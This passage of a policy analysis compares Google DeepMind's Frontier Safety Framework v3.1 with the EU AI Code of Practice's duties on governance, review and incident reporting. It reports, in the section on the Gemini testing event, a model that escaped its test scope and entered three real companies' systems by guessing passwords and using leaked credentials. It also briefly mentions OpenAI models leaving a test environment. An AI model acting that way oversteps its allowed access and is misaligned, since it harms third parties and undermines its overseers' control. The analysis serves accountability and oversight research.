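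If Google did receive the questions, it had to address several points on which its public documents are weakest. It has not published criteria for giving external evaluators access after release, and its framework leaves out many of the Code's specific security measures. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and the company then risks a fine for not responding. Mätzler notes that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits that gradual approach.

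### Verdicts on submission and publication

| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Give the AI Office a Model Report on every covered model | Not shown in public; Google's own disclosure clause covers only unmitigated risks at a CCL |
| Submit it by market placement, or send an interim report and follow up within 15 business days | Not shown in public |
| Submit it without redactions, except where national security law requires them | Not shown in public |
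| Update it when the justification weakens, and every six months for the most capable models | Not shown in public; Google says only that it "may" update its risk assessments and safety cases |
| Publish a summary where systemic risk makes it necessary | Met in practice only for Argon's test results and safety mitigations; not shown in public for its security mitigations |

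## Assigning responsibility and reviewing the framework

The assessments, safeguards and reports described so far depend on people at Google having the authority to delay a release and enough evidence to know when to do so. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to give such people clear responsibilities. Measure 1.3 requires them to check regularly whether their Framework is still adequate and whether their staff follow it. Google's public text meets much of the review duty, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for what.

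### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's text divides the work on systemic risk into four responsibilities:

- **Ownership:** managing the risks and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the owners and checking their work, including by conducting risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** giving the board or a similar body an informed opinion on whether the company's processes are adequate.
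- **Oversight:** supervising all of this from above.

Suppose a provider wants to release a model with strong biology skills. The head of product owns the risk and must get the safeguards ready. A chief risk officer, who has no part in building or selling the model, assesses the risk and objects if the safeguards look weak. The head of internal audit checks whether that assessment was good enough and reports to a board committee, which can question all of them. If the head of product did all four jobs, the person under most pressure to launch would also decide whether the launch was safe.

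The Code presumes that a signatory fulfils Measure 8.1 if it meets a condition for each responsibility. The conditions are not compulsory, so a company with an unusual structure can show in another way that it has assigned responsibilities clearly. The strictest condition is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development. The executives who own the risk, however, should be responsible for those areas. This lets them change how the company builds its models but also gives them a conflict of interest, so someone else has to monitor them. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler conditions, but Google is too large to qualify.

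DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* in October 2026. The paper concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It interprets the measure by its ordinary wording, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also compares the measure with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. The principles it considers include *effet utile*, which holds that EU law should have a practical effect and is useful for judging Google's text.

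### Google's paragraph on governance

Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph governance section to version 3.1. It describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" that includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. It also states that Google has clearly defined responsibilities and allocated them "across all levels of the organization", which is almost exactly the wording of Measure 8.1.

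The four conditions in Measure 8.1 make a basic checklist for the framework as a whole:

| Responsibility | Condition in the Code | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates and assessments of the framework |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, with duties passed down to operational managers | No role named |
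| Support and monitoring | At least one executive with no responsibility for research or product development | Legal, compliance and safety reviews, but no executive named |
| Assurance | A party such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function and outside assurance as appropriate | Penetration tests and other assessments of security; no audit function mentioned |

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility. This requirement would have almost no practical effect if a company could meet it just by stating that it had allocated responsibility, so the principle of *effet utile* counts against treating Google's paragraph as sufficient.

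Google has been more specific about one model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed that model's safety case in 2025, so at least one named body has taken part in these decisions. Whether the council could meet the oversight condition depends on its members and powers. If the executives who run research sit on it, it could help them manage the risk but could hardly supervise them independently. A board committee at Alphabet, Google's parent company, might meet the condition better if its mandate covered systemic risk from AI models.

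The unredacted Framework that Google gives the AI Office may name the people and bodies involved, but publishing job titles doesn't help attackers, and competitors have published theirs. In their study of 12 company frameworks, Stelling and colleagues describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and deployment decisions under the company's 2025 policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, and the board could reverse management's decisions.

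A role's title may not make its responsibilities clear. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer made the decisions or challenged those made by others. Under Measure 8.1, making the decisions would count as ownership, while challenging them would count as support and monitoring. Google would therefore need to publish a sentence or two on each role's powers as well as its title.

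Assurance is weak across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies in the study, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that internal assurance has received comparatively little attention, although external evaluations and safety frameworks have multiplied.

The scope of an audit also matters. The AI company G42 committed to internal audits of compliance with its policy, and Anthropic limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an audit could confirm that staff had tested a model's safeguards on schedule without assessing whether the tests were hard enough. The Code calls for assurance that the processes are adequate, which a check on procedure alone would not provide.

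### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage systemic risk. A safety team that has to wait for the product team to finish with the company's chips may test a model less thoroughly than a determined attacker would. Version 3.1 does not mention resources for managing risk.

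Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Its suggested indicators include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Another indicator is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that the person reasonably believes to be true.

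Google's framework contains no equivalent commitments, but their absence is weak evidence about conditions inside the company. Google may cover whistleblowing and incentives in its staff policies, and any company can claim to have a good culture. Survey results would be more useful than such claims. If Google published the share of its safety staff who felt able to object to a launch, outsiders could see whether it fell as commercial pressure grew.

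### How the review duties differ

Google's clause on reviewing its framework resembles Measure 1.3 closely, but the Code requires more from the review and from what follows it.

| Point | Google's framework | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, counted from placing the model on the market |
| Early review | Reasonable grounds to believe that adequacy or adherence "has been" materially undermined | The same, but also when it "will be" |
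| Period considered | Not stated | Current practice and the next 12 months |
| Failures to follow the framework | Assesses adherence and draws on a record of it | Covers each instance and the reasons for it |
| Risk of future failures | No commitment | Remediation plans |
| Updates after the review | Google "may" make them | The signatory makes them as appropriate, without undue delay |
| Changelog | A list of changes for version 3.1 | How and why the Framework changed, for every update |

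The different starting dates for the yearly review should not cause problems. Google releases models throughout the year, but a framework review every April would fall within 12 months of any release. Google has also revised the framework more often than it promises, publishing versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, at most nine months apart.

The 12-month outlook is a more important difference. According to press coverage, less than six months after version 3.1 came out, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the only CCLs Google had set for CBRN and cyber. A review in April that looked a year ahead would have had to consider this possibility, and whether Google needed a higher level in each domain. Google may have done this privately. It lists research, information from industry forums, evaluation results and its record of adherence as sources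 for its review, but it doesn't commit to using them for a forecast.

The duty to explain failures would help a company learn from small lapses. Suppose a team gives outside customers a new model a week before the governance body approves it, because a contract specified the date. Under the Code, the company would have to record the lapse and its cause in its next assessment. If it had signed other contracts like that one, it would also need a plan to prevent a repeat, such as making access conditional on approval. Google's clause would probably reveal the lapse, but it doesn't commit the company to explaining or correcting it.

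Google's changelog gives a version number and date for each edition. It lists six changes in version 3.1 but gives no reason for most of them. The clearest exception is the entry on stronger security, which Google says is meant to protect against non-state actors and insiders. In the entry on misalignment, Google says it incorporated an exploratory domain into a combined one. Readers can't learn from this entry that Google replaced the earlier misalignment CCLs with a single TCL, or why. Google may have had a good reason, such as being unable to measure the old levels reliably. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such explanations, outsiders can't easily tell a justified revision from a weakened commitment.

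### Whether the Gemini testing event calls for an early review

The test in which a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems took place in May 2026, four months before Google confirmed it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the outside evaluator Irregular was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model had unintended access to the internet. The model guessed passwords until it got into one company's systems, and it entered the other two using login details it found in a public repository.

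Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the companies suffered no damage (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)). Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment. It made sure the three companies knew what had happened and worked with its testing partner to change the procedures.

The case illustrates why a company needs to assign responsibility for a risk clearly. Irregular said that the model was not supposed to be able to get online. But Sabin cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each expected the tests to run. If each organisation assumes that the other has secured the test, neither may check the internet connection. Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins,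 spoke publicly about the response, but her quoted statements do not identify who had been responsible for the risk beforehand.

Under Measure 1.3, serious incidents and near misses can be grounds for an early review if they likely indicate that the systemic risks of at least one model are unacceptable. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Gemini event was at least a near miss, because the harm could have been serious if the model had deleted files or copied customer data before it recognised its mistake.

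It is harder to tell what the event shows about Google's models. The innocent explanation is plausible, since the model was following instructions to hack a company and the test setup pointed it towards a real one. It also stopped without being told to. But a careful human tester would confirm that a system was within the agreed scope before guessing its passwords, and the model apparently identified the problem only after it had got in.

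The stronger case for a review is a gap in the framework itself. Google relies on dangerous capability tests to find out whether a model needs safeguards, but version 3.1 has no specific rules for keeping those tests away from real systems. A test could therefore cause the kind of harm it was supposed to help prevent. The Code also counts incidents with similar models, and Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to incidents with other companies' models. Several accidents in the same kind of test suggest a weakness in the process rather than bad luck.

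These facts gave Google reasonable grounds for an early review under both its own clause and the Code. The review could be narrow, because the Code requires only an "appropriate" assessment. It could cover internet access during tests, checks on the names and addresses of fictional targets, and the division of duties between Google and its evaluators. Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July, so Google's grounds arose then rather than in September, when the public learned of the event. The changes to the testing procedures may have resulted from such a review, but Google has not said so. The absence of a new edition is weak evidence that no review took place, since a review can conclude that the framework needs no changes.

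### Whether Google had to report the event

Commitment 9 requires a signatory to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but not isolated near misses. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days after the signatory learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
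| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights duties | 15 |

The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the Gemini event was a serious cybersecurity breach and Google learned of it in late July, the first report was due by early August.

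The model entered protected systems without permission, and the Code's examples of serious breaches include cyberattacks. This supports reporting the incident, although the absence of damage is a reason to call it a near miss. The Commission's treatment of a similar case also supports reporting. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The facts may differ from Google's case, but the example shows that an accident during testing can fall under the reporting duty.

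It is not publicly known whether Google sent a report. Google's framework mentions reporting incidents in its risk domains but sets no deadline and doesn't name the AI Office.

In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the matter as the rules' first enforcement test. The outcome will matter to Google because it could help settle lawyers' disagreement over how far the Act applies when a test goes wrong. Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that regulators should specify which mitigations they could require. One possibility is restricting a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

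### How outsiders have graded Google's framework

The study by Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI gives the most detailed grades. The researchers scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% meant a framework did not mention the practice, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers produced the first scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

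| Dimension | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies | Composite of the best practices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The last column combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. No company has a framework that good, but each practice in it has already been adopted by at least one company.

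Google came fifth overall, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%) and Meta (21%), but only tenth on governance. It scored zero for having an executive risk officer, a management risk committee and a central risk function, and 10% for internal audit. It did better on tracking risks, with 50%.

The four dimensions count equally, so it is easy to work out how much governance lowers Google's result:

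overall score = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) ÷ 4

If Google matched Anthropic's governance score of 49%, its overall score would rise to about 30%. Matching the composite's 75% would raise it to about 36%, higher than any company's in the study. Google would need to create the roles if they don't exist, or describe them if they do, but neither would require any advance in the science of AI safety.

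The study is a limited guide to compliance. Its criteria resemble parts of the Code but do not follow it measure by measure, so Google's 20% score does not mean it meets a fifth of its duties. The researchers graded only what the frameworks contained, so a company with good unpublished practices would score poorly. They could not assess whether the promised processes worked. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, although the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

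The scope of an assessment can change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google, while AI Lab Watch, which considered a broader range of safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The two results are compatible because a company can do more safety work than its rival but make vaguer promises about it.

The study's quotations from Google match version 3.0, and its assessment period closed before version 3.1 came out. Some of Google's later changes would probably raise its scores, such as the CBRN TCL, which adds a step below the CCL, and the new rule for accepting misalignment risk. Removing the old misalignment levels could lower other scores, since the researchers had credited Google for dividing that risk into more detailed parts. The new governance paragraph would probably add little because it names neither an auditor nor a risk officer, though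 its escalation procedures might earn a few points. Self-review also earns little credit in the study, as xAI received only 10% for internal audit after promising to review its own adherence.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 tables, which also cover version 3.0, are closer to a compliance check because they follow the Code's measures. Their discussion of Google's misalignment levels is out of date as of version 3.1, but their findings on how Google chooses its risk domains and on its unpublished harm scenarios are still current.

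An earlier mapping by Stelling and colleagues, published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative in July 2025, compared companies' public documents with the third draft of the Code. Google's framework was then at version 2.0. The draft had 16 safety and security commitments and the final chapter has ten, so the mapping's numbering no longer matches. The mapping collects passages relevant to each measure without grading them, so a listed passage shows that a company has addressed a subject, but not that it has done what the Code requires. Because the mapping predates two revisions of Google's framework, it is most useful for tracing how Google's promises have changed.

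### Verdicts on responsibility, review and incidents

| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Describe in the Framework how the company allocates responsibility | Not shown in public, since Google states that it has done so but names no body or role |
| Assign oversight to a board committee or independent body | Not shown in public; a named council reviewed one safety case, but its independence is unclear |
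| Assign ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance | Not shown in public |
| Provide adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture | Not shown in public |
| Review the Framework every 12 months | Met in the text |
| Review it early when adequacy or adherence is in doubt | Met in the text for problems that have already arisen; not shown in public for foreseeable ones |
| Look 12 months ahead in the review | Not shown in public |
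| Explain failures to follow the Framework and plan remedies | Met in the text for assessing adherence; not shown in public for reasons and remedies |
| Update the Framework without undue delay after a review | Not shown in public, since Google says only that it "may" make changes |
| Publish a changelog with reasons | Met in practice only for the list of changes in version 3.1; not shown in public for most of the reasons |
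| Report serious incidents to the AI Office on time | Not shown in public |
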